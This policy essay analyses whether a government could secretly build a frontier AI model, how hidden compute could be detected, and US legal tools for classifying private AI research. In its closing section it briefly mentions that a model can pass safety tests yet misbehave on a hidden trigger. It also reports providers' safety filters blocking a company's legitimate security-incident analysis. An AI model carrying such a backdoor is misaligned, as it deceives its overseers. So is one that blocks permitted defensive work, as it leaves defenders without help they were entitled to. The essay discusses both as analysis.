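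### Where the disagreement lies

For a secret frontier project to exist, officials have to see the capability as decisive, choose direct control rather than contracts and rules, decide to hide the project, and succeed in carrying it out. The probabilities multiply, so someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, ends up at about 24% for the whole project. A person can therefore think each step is likely and still think the project is unlikely.

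| Step | Who accepts it | Who doubts it or leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Officials see AI as decisive | Aschenbrenner, the Commission and the Harrises; Hendrycks and colleagues also think superintelligence could be decisive | RAND's marathon paper rejects the idea of one decisive invention; RAND's strategy paper leaves the question open |
| They choose direct control | Aschenbrenner predicts it; the Commission recommends a government programme | Those who expect soft nationalisation, and Segal; the Harrises want officials to supervise while companies do the research |
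| They choose secrecy | Aschenbrenner and the Harrises, for the weights and methods | Nobody in this debate makes a detailed case for hiding that the project exists |
| They can carry it out | Aschenbrenner, if the companies take part | Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage; many of the Harrises' specialists doubt that the government could manage it |

People disagree most clearly about whether the government would choose direct control. Ratcliffe's speech combines the nuclear comparison with a policy of buying from companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts his main premises about technical progress but disputes that a project has to follow. More capable models alone may not settle this disagreement, because both sides can account for them. A failure of the softer methods would be more informative. If China stole a leading model despite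 official help with security, or a company refused the government something vital and no competitor could replace it, direct control would look much more attractive. Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies was fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger for a government project.

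## Could a government build a frontier model in secret?

To build a frontier model in secret, a government would need to obtain chips, electricity, money and researchers without outsiders noticing. American intelligence agencies would start at a disadvantage because they are short of modern chips. A government probably couldn't hide a data centre as big as the largest commercial ones, but it would have a much better chance of hiding a project inside a publicly known data centre.

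### The agencies' chip shortage

In May 2026, a shortage of one product, Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, kept the newest versions of ChatGPT off the agencies' classified networks. According to the New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy current chips and the infrastructure they need. It was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing capacity sooner.

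Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for a suitable data centre. Grace Blackwell chips need a very large power supply and special liquid cooling. The classified cloud has its own buildings and stricter security rules, so Amazon, its main provider, can't quickly convert a commercial data centre for secret work. Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year, so if an agency takes two years to fund, build and approve a site, two newer chips will probably be out before the site opens.

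Companies are adding capacity for government work. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025, and *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon has offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. The cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres accredited for secret work, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Amazon and Nvidia announced federal "AI factories" with 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). These plans are public, but outsiders can't check what the agencies will run on the chips.

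It is unclear whether Congress has approved the $9 billion. In June the White House sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, mostly for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no money in the request dedicated to AI software, though Lackey's employer sells such software to the military. On 23 November the 2027 budget was still unsettled, according to the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, quoted in *Coons* (Beinart, 2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend that date. Stopgap laws normally continue existing programmes and don't start new ones.

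Outsiders may never learn the answer from the budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, and $9 billion would be less than 1% of that. Congress puts the detailed intelligence amounts in a classified schedule, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains, and the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also has one. The budget can therefore hide $9 billion. But officials described this secret request to reporters before Congress had voted on it, which suggests that a larger one would be hard to keep secret.

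The $9 billion request is small by the companies' standards. In February 2026, Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion in capital spending for the year, or roughly $9 billion every 16 days.

A black budget could probably absorb the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips, but a cluster ten times as large would crowd out much of what the agencies already do. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network, building and power supply (a round number for illustration), the smaller cluster costs $5 billion. The larger one costs $50 billion, which is more than 60% of the whole intelligence request for 2019.

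### The national laboratories as a base

The Department of Energy's laboratories are the obvious place for a government project. They run supercomputers on secret networks and employ thousands of people with clearances. They also have an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the department to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents. A month earlier, the department and Nvidia had announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

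In principle, a machine like Solstice could train a strong general model. But it is a public project for open science, and the researchers who expect to use it would notice if it were unavailable for months. Los Alamos doesn't seem to have much computing to spare either, since demand for o3 overwhelmed its system as soon as the model arrived.

Congress has also openly given the weapons side little money for AI. MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI Cyber Programs* lists $115 million for using AI to speed up nuclear national security missions. At $50,000 a chip, that would buy 2,300 chips. So the laboratories could give a secret project secure sites and cleared staff, but the project would still need far more chips and people who have trained a frontier model before.

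### Finding researchers who can get a clearance

Most of those people work for companies, and many of them couldn't get a clearance quickly or at all. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and investigators look closely at foreign relatives and contacts, so even researchers who have become citizens might wait a long time. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. The estimate is based on where people took their first degree, so it can include some who are now American citizens and others who never left China.

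Suppose recruiters identify 600 suitable people at the leading companies. If half are citizens, two-thirds of those pass the background check, and half of those who pass accept the job, the project gets 100 people. Aschenbrenner expected such a project to need a few hundred.

Government pay would deter some researchers. The ordinary civil service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, whereas Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The government could get around the scale by using contractors, who already run the weapons laboratories. Compensating for isolation would be harder. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

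Not everyone would have to live like that. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. The strictest rules could therefore apply to small groups. This makes the weights easier to protect from theft but does less to hide the project's existence, because people who never touch the weights can still work out what they are helping to build.

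AI may reduce the need for staff. If models can do much of the research, a government that obtained a company's best internal model could run thousands of copies of it in place of researchers who can't get security clearances. Fewer people would then know about the project, but it would need more chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers.

### What 100,000 hidden chips would look like

A government hiding 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 130 megawatts to run them at full load, before adding the power for cooling. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce limits on AI hardware, uses 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts.

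A hidden cluster would have few other sites to blend in with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The hidden cluster would be at least 100 megawatts, and an intelligence service could examine that many sites one at a time.

The cluster would still be too small to match the leading companies in 2026. xAI opened a cluster with 100,000 H100s in 2024. OpenAI and its partners planned their campus in Abilene, Texas, for about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly nine times the power of the example cluster. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt.

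It could still train a serious model, given time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. The whole cluster would then manage:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

At that rate it would reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^27 in about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A government could exceed even the highest limit within a year, using chips that the leading companies would consider old.

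### How someone might find it

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible in both ordinary and infrared satellite images. A 10-megawatt site may occupy only about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and it doesn't show how well the program would detect a site that a government had disguised, for example by building it next to a factory that already has cooling towers.

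Electricity records would show a constant load of 130 megawatts, but an investigator would need the utility's cooperation to see them. A government could tell its utilities to withhold the records, or it could generate the power on site.

Many of the chips can be traced because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The hidden cluster would need a tenth of that million. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips.

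Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret buildings. One reason is that one training run can be spread across several data centres. A government could divide its 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts, which is below the level at which Clymer's program worked.

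People might also give the project away. Builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers would all know something about it, and a foreign service might notice well-known researchers leaving their companies without an obvious new job, as Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as ways to check on other countries. They say it is unclear how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

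Finally, a foreign intelligence service can intercept messages or hack the project's computers. It doesn't need anyone's permission to try. But outsiders can't judge how often this works, and a project that keeps its computers off the internet leaves less to intercept.

### How weak clues add up

Each of these methods could easily fail, but the project stays secret only if they all fail. The table shows an invented probability of each method exposing the example cluster over the project's lifetime.

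| Method | Main weakness | Invented chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | The site can share a location with other heavy industry | 30% |
| Power records | The government can generate its own power or silence the utility | 25% |
| Chip supply | Records may show the owner but not the location | 40% |
| Informants | A small, loyal staff may not talk | 35% |
| Signals intelligence | Isolated networks leave little to intercept | 20% |

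If the methods are independent, the chance that all five fail is:

0.70 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.16

The combined chance of discovery is therefore about 84%, although no single method has more than a 40% chance of detecting the project. If careful concealment halves every number in the table, the combined chance only falls to about 56%.

In practice, the methods are not fully independent. A government that put the cluster on a military base with its own power station would weaken the evidence from both satellite images and power records, so the true figure could be lower. Investigators also have to rule out false alarms. If they wrongly suspect 5% of 1,000 large data centres, they have 50 sites to clear.

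Splitting the cluster into 20 small sites wouldn't necessarily keep it secret. If each site had an independent 10% chance of being found, the chance of at least one being found would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. One discovery might lead investigators to the others, since the sites would have to exchange data and might share suppliers.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion without these numbers. They consider a 100,000-chip site difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out that someone could do it.

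All this assumes an investigator with the resources of a foreign intelligence service. American journalists can buy satellite images and talk to informants, but they can't tap a laboratory's communications. An American project might therefore stay hidden from the American public long after China had found it.

### Hiding the work inside a known data centre

Most of these methods work by finding a building or missing chips. They are much less useful if a company trains the secret model in its own data centre, because cooling towers are normal there, the utility expects the load, and the chips are with their registered owner. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the problem of showing that nobody has a hidden data centre from that of accounting for everything that runs in the known ones.

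A government might go about it like this:

1. It signs a classified contract with a company and clears a small team of the company's researchers.
2. The company reserves some of its chips under an ordinary label, such as internal research.
3. The team starts from the company's best unreleased model.
4. It trains the model further under government direction and moves the finished weights to a classified network.

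Only informants and signals intelligence would still have much chance of exposing this. With the table's numbers, the chance of discovery falls from 84% to 48%. If the small team also cut the chance of a leak from 35% to 15%, the chance of discovery would fall to 32%.

Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to tell what a data centre is computing from outside signs, such as power consumption, when a state is trying to deceive the observer. They suggest "compute accounting" instead. Inspectors would check a data centre's log of what its chips have done, partly by repeating some of the work, and then see whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to do this, and a government could refuse it.

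VandeHei reports that companies and officials kept their talks about encryption secret for months. This is only modest evidence that they could keep a frontier model secret, because talks involve few people and use no chips. A long training run would also involve the engineers who assign chips to jobs, and they would see a very large job that nobody would explain.

Whether customers noticed would depend on the company. In May 2026 Anthropic was so short of computing power that Claude had outages, and the company sometimes rationed access at busy hours. Losing 100,000 chips would have made this worse. Amazon could hide a loss of that size more easily, since 100,000 chips would be 5% of the two million in its expansion with Nvidia.

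Government security work could also provide cover for a secret project. In June 2026 Trump told the national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Officials now have a legitimate reason to be inside these buildings, so employees could infer very little from seeing a few more of them there.

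The most plausible route to a secret frontier project in the United States is through an existing AI company. The government could use the company's staff and chips, which would get around the agencies' own chip shortage, and there would be no new building for outsiders to find. But the government would need a willing company or a legal way to compel one, and the company's managers would know about the project from the start.

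### Could China do it?

China would find it easier than the United States to keep a project secret, but harder to obtain the computing power. Its government has more control over utilities, the press and large companies, so foreign investigators could learn little from power records and informants would take greater risks. It could also recruit from the many leading researchers who studied in China and stayed, without most of the clearance problems that an American project would face.

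But China has far fewer advanced chips. Epoch estimates that it has 1.12 million of the 20.2 million, and in May 2026 the United States still barred exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The example cluster would take about 9% of China's known supply, compared with about 0.5% of the rest of the world's. A government that diverted that many chips would probably slow its own companies, whose customers and rivals might notice.

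Smuggled or unrecorded chips could make up some of the difference, and a hidden Chinese cluster might be easier to build from these than from chips a known company had declared. The US Commerce Department is trying to reduce the supply, and in November it issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

Satellites can photograph China without its permission, so a new site of 100 megawatts or more would risk detection there too. As in the United States, the better hiding place is a company's existing data centre. Foreign observers would then have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and changes in what Chinese companies do publicly. The strongest Chinese developers publish their model weights. If one suddenly stopped and its best-known researchers disappeared from public view, that would be a reason to look more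 closely, though the company might just have decided to charge for its models.

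## Can US law classify AI research done by private companies?

A government that wanted to hide a project inside an AI company would need the company's agreement or a legal way to compel it. No US law lets officials declare a company's own AI research secret just because it is dangerous. Some laws apply to parts of that research, but the government gets far more control when a company signs a contract to do secret work.

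### The classification order

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets the ordinary classification rules, is still in force. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office confirmed this in August 2026 in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The main obstacle is the ownership test in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Even the order's definition of "information" covers only material that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Knowledge that a company developed with its own money, staff and chips therefore falls outside the order. An official can't classify a company's new attack on a cipher merely because cryptology is one of the subjects the order lists.

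"Control" is the vaguest part of the test. If the NSA examines a company's model, it can classify its own results, because government staff produced them. It is less clear whether reporting a company's discovery to the NSA puts it under government control. If it did, the rule would penalise companies for reporting problems, since a company that stayed silent would keep its right to publish.

Companies with government contracts, licences or grants must also protect anything an employee produces and thinks needs classifying, and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The ownership test still applies, so a contractor's unrelated commercial research should remain free of classification. A company can challenge a decision, but the final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. According to ISOO, more than half were there because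 agencies had missed their deadlines.

The order's limit on classifying basic research adds little protection for a company, because the order doesn't cover the company's independent research anyway. University scientists are further protected by National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. When the federal government funds such research, the directive makes classification the only way to restrict the results, unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify the research before it awards the money. But the directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, which companies restrict for their own reasons, so it does little for a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. A president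 could also withdraw the directive without Congress's approval.

### Born secret and the Progressive case

US law does cover private research on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, so it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a professor worked it out alone. This doctrine is known as "born secret".

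The act reverses the executive order's default, under which information is secret only if an official classifies it. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, Restricted Data stays secret until officials release it, which requires finding that publication would pose no "undue risk". The U.S. Code's criminal provision, *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully". Another section provides for injunctions, or court orders, to stop people who are about to break these rules.

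The act doesn't cover a better way to train a language model, because that isn't data about atomic weapons, but it could cover a model's answers. If a company tested whether its model could design a nuclear bomb and the model produced a workable improvement, the company would probably have Restricted Data on its servers, even if no official had decided to classify it.

The government has tested the doctrine against a publisher only once. In 1979 it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The judge issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and scheduled a full hearing for a week later (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). On 28 March he blocked publication while the case continued.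 He reasoned that free speech could not protect information capable of destroying life, and free speech with it. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia, this is one of very few cases in which a US court has issued an injunction to stop a story.

The appeal never produced a ruling. In September another newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed the article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009). Parker considers the trial judge's opinion a continuing precedent for classification cases, but it doesn't bind other courts. Nobody therefore knows whether the Supreme Court would accept the born-secret doctrine even for hydrogen bombs. The injunction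 held for about six months, then failed because it did not cover everyone who knew the secret.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to every technical field, including AI, and Federation of American Scientists notes that it covers even private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out the procedure for a private invention:

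1. The inventor or company applies for a patent.
2. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publication might harm national security, the commissioner shows the application to the defence agencies.
3. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent.
4. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. During a war or a declared national emergency, it stays in force without renewal.

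The owner can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. An owner who publishes anyway can lose all claims based on the invention and face up to two years in prison. The owner can also ask the USPTO to lift or relax the order, but the USPTO forwards these requests to the defence agency for a decision, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). It expects only about 25 requests a year.

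The number of new secrecy orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 356 in the 2024 fiscal year, when 6,471 were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of the new orders, and the NSA sponsored two. None of the 2024 orders applied to private inventors working without government support, compared with 25 the year before. The video *Your patent sucks* gives 18 orders on such inventors for 2025 and a more recent total of 6,543 orders in force, but it is a weaker source than the Patent Office.

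Orders on private inventors are called "John Doe" orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought they might be especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, but found no sign that anyone had brought one. Inventors may see little point in an expensive lawsuit over something they can't discuss.

The act's weakness is that it applies only when someone files a patent application. The Patent Office has nothing to review if a company keeps a training method as a trade secret or a researcher posts a paper online. Patents also suit fast-moving AI research badly, because an inventor has to describe the method publicly in exchange for protection that may arrive years later.

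### Export controls as a substitute

Export controls are the closest substitute for classification when the government doesn't own the research, because they apply to private technology and the Commerce Department can impose some of them by letter, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. They restrict who may receive a technology, and can prevent researchers from sharing it with foreign colleagues in the same office. In a company with many foreign researchers, such a rule could stop a method from circulating almost as effectively as a secrecy order.

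Export controls are much weaker against publication. The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt technology that is already public, and also protect a researcher who submits a paper to a journal intending to publish it. Oddly, a company might therefore need a licence to explain a method privately to one foreign engineer, but not to publish it for the whole world.

Courts have also limited the use of export rules against researchers. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a requirement to get an arms export licence before publishing an encryption program. A trial court treated the program as speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and isn't binding precedent. Mark and Scher (2025) use it to work out what free-speech law might protect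 in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to AI regulation.

Mark and Scher conclude that free-speech law probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because people don't communicate ideas by exchanging billions of numbers that no one can read. If they are right, restricting the export of a model file would carry much less legal risk for the government than restricting the publication of a paper that explains how to make one. Critics could reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, which makes the file harder to separate from speech than most software.

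### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other work. In February 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful use", the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make the company supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court ruled on whether the threat was lawful.

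Even if the Pentagon could have compelled a delivery, that would not have let it silence Anthropic's researchers. Mark and Scher argue that the act exists to increase the supply of critical goods, which makes it a poor basis for restricting AI. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the act, and no one challenged it before Trump rescinded it. This is weak support for a broader reading of the act, because no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

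The act might still offer an indirect route to secrecy. If the government lawfully forced a company to build a special military model, the company would be producing that model for the government, and officials could then try to classify the work under the ordinary executive order. This combination is untested, and it would cover only what the company was forced to build, not the rest of its research.

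### What a company can sign away

Contracts avoid most of these problems. When a company agrees to do secret work, the contract specifies what is classified, and the results meet the executive order's test because the company produced them for the government. With some exceptions, a standard Pentagon clause also prohibits contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without approval.

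The company's researchers also sign individual agreements, which courts enforce firmly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without letting the agency review it. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld his agreement and let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government conceded that he had revealed no classified information. A researcher who has signed such an agreement therefore has a much weaker free-speech claim than one who has not.

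Access to secret data can extend the government's control beyond the contract's product. If a researcher learns from an NSA briefing that a certain approach to breaking a cipher works, and later develops it in a commercial project, the resulting paper might restate secret information in another form, which the executive order still treats as secret. The researcher would also struggle to prove that the idea came from elsewhere. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its cleared staff apart from its commercial researchers, but then its best people can't easily do both secret and commercial work.

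Contracts are probably the most powerful legal tool for creating a classified tier. They require no new law, companies agree to them voluntarily, and outsiders may never see the terms. A company could refuse, but it would lose the work and possibly its good relations with the government.

### Could the government stop one paper?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech or publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War, even though it was classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and Mark and Scher treat this as the test that a ban on AI research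 would have to pass.

Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that regulate speech without banning it outright. Such a scheme needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government must justify each refusal. If the NSA's review of new models became compulsory, it would be hard to show that it has clear standards, because the review's criteria are secret.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a faster way to break a cipher that banks use and wants to post a paper about it. The researcher has never held a clearance, and no government contract covers the work.

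A researcher who wants to publish a discovery would first need the employer's permission, because the company probably owns the discovery and can forbid publication. The First Amendment doesn't help, since it restrains only the government. The researcher would have a better case if officials had coerced the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech. But the researcher would need evidence of a threat, and there may be none, because a company that depends on government goodwill might comply with a polite request.

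If the company supports publication, the government has these options:

| Tool | Could it stop the paper? | How fast? | What could the researcher argue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | No, unless the government owns or controls the work | An official can decide at once | The company did the work for itself |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | Does not apply | A cipher is not nuclear data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if someone has applied for a patent on the method | Probably weeks or months, for review | There is no application, or the order is a prior restraint |
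| Export controls | They could stop private sharing with foreigners, but probably not open publication | Possibly the same day, by letter | The rules exempt published research |
| Defense Production Act | Probably not | Days | The act is about supply |
| Contract or secrecy agreement | Yes, if one covers the work | At once | The discovery is outside its terms |
| Court injunction | Possibly | A day or two for a temporary order | The danger is not direct, immediate and irreparable |

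The government's best chance would be to go straight to court. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the danger looks serious enough, and appeals can also move quickly. The Pentagon Papers case took 15 days from the government's first lawsuit to the Supreme Court's decision. But the government would have no statute that expressly authorizes injunctions against AI research, as it did for nuclear weapons information in the 1979 Progressive case.

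The outcome would depend heavily on what the attack can do. If it needs more computing power than anyone has, the damage is not immediate and the government should lose. If it works on rented computers and banks have no replacement cipher ready, officials could demonstrate it to the judge in a closed courtroom and would have a much stronger case. The researcher could reply that others will soon find the same method, as Anthropic and OpenAI separately found encryption weaknesses, and that banks need the details to protect themselves. The judge might compromise by letting the researcher announce that the cipher is weak but delaying publication of the method for a few months. A ready-made attack program would probably get less protection than a paper explaining the mathematics.

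The government could also threaten prosecution after publication. One section of the Espionage Act makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes or codebreaking. It defines classified information as anything that an agency has "specifically designated" for limited circulation. The definition doesn't explicitly require that the government own the information, so a prosecutor might argue that an agency could designate a private discovery. The argument would be new and risky, and a trial could reveal more about the attack. Mark and Scher cite this danger as one reason the government handles many leaks through internal discipline instead, but it can't discipline someone who doesn't work for it.

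All these tools require officials to know about the paper before it is posted. The researcher could post it in a minute, and no injunction would retrieve the copies. The government therefore depends on companies to warn it about discoveries, so officials have a practical reason not to respond to every warning by imposing secrecy.

### A born-secret law for AI

Congress would have to pass a new statute to make AI research secret from the moment someone produces it. Mark and Scher find no existing authority for this and suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model. The law would have to name an agency, define the secret research, set penalties and create a way to release material that no longer needs protection. To survive a free-speech challenge, it would also need to limit bans on publication to cases where the government had strong evidence of severe harm.

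The agency would have to act faster than agencies normally do. A major new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more in final review. These steps can take seven or eight months in total, not counting the time to write the rule. Approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might cover some of its rules. The exemptions would let the agency act faster but would also remove some of the public's few chances to see how it understood its powers.

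Secret AI research would be harder to define than secret nuclear research, because nuclear law can refer to bombs, plutonium and enriched uranium. An AI law might cover any method that halves the computing needed to train a frontier model, but the same method might improve a weather forecast or a translation program. A researcher might not know that a method worked on frontier models until a company had tried it on one, so a student could break the law without knowing it by emailing a promising result to a friend.

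The main argument for such a law is that nobody can take back a published discovery. A licensing system for models could block a dangerous product while the method for building it still spread. Supporters can also point to the lack of widely publicised cases of terrorists or other private groups getting nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have helped prevent this, at least indirectly. A statute might also protect researchers better than informal pressure does, if it gave them written rules, deadlines and access to a court.

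Plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to obtain, which could explain the nuclear record even if much of the science had leaked. This weakens the comparison with AI. Frontier training also needs scarce equipment, but many algorithms need only a computer, and foreign researchers could publish the same ideas without breaking American law. Enforcement would be difficult even among people with clearances. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, leaked Top Secret documents in online chat rooms. Mark and Scher accept that secrecy for AI research would be harder to enforce.

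They also concede that the constitutional basis is uncertain. Writing in September 2025, they saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to what the government could show for the hydrogen bomb. The encryption findings might now give a court more concrete evidence. But a dangerous attack on one cipher would justify a temporary law about such attacks much better than a law that made all research in a field secret from the moment it was created.

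## Would secrecy make frontier AI safer or more dangerous?

A born-secret law for AI would be justified only if secrecy made the research safer. It might do so by making powerful models harder to steal and keeping dangerous discoveries from spreading. But it could also hide mistakes from the people most likely to notice them. The effect on safety depends largely on what a project hides. Protecting a model's weights is very different from suppressing a test result that shows the model deceives its users, though a classified project would probably do both.

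### Does secrecy stop theft?

Thieves can't plan to steal a model they don't know exists. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a 2025 article by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney for AI Frontiers, explains why unreleased models are attractive targets. A public model is already months old, so a rival that wants to catch up has to steal an internal one. The theft could be far cheaper than a training run costing close to $1 billion.

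Companies may not be able to stop attacks by a determined state. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 RAND scale on which level one stops amateur hackers and level five withstands the most capable attackers. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5, a leading model in 2025, as in line with level two. A company that moved to level five on its own would pay a great deal and might fall behind less careful competitors. A government project could impose the same measures and cover the cost.

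But a developer can have strong security without total secrecy. It can guard the weights and methods while publishing what a model can do and which tests it failed, because nobody can rebuild a model from its test scores. Government involvement also doesn't guarantee good security. In July 2025, a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

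Secrecy can also make sabotage harder to detect. Researchers showed in 2024 that a model can pass safety tests and still misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. If a foreign agent planted such a trigger in a secret model, only a few cleared testers would have a chance of finding it. More testers would help, though perhaps not by much if the saboteur chose the trigger well.

### Does it contain dangerous findings?

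Nobody can withdraw a method for breaking a cipher or making a virus more infectious once it is published, so even a few months of secrecy can be valuable. Acharya and Delaney suggest using the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release as an "adaptation buffer" for defenders, much as Executive Order 14409 does with its trusted partners.

This only works if the right defenders have access. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, was investigating an attack on its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

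Those filters were company policy, unrelated to classification, but a classified tier would put more defenders in the same position. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its access programme for cyber defenders only after the attack. Officials who pick trusted partners in advance have to guess who will need help.

Secrecy therefore makes sense for specific findings until the people who must fix the problem have been warned. It makes much less sense for whole models, because a model that can find a flaw can often help those people repair it.

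### Could a secret leader afford to slow down?

Companies that compete closely are afraid to pause for safety work, since a rival might overtake them. A single project with a long lead could use some of that time to check its models. If the project were also secret, rivals might not know they were behind.

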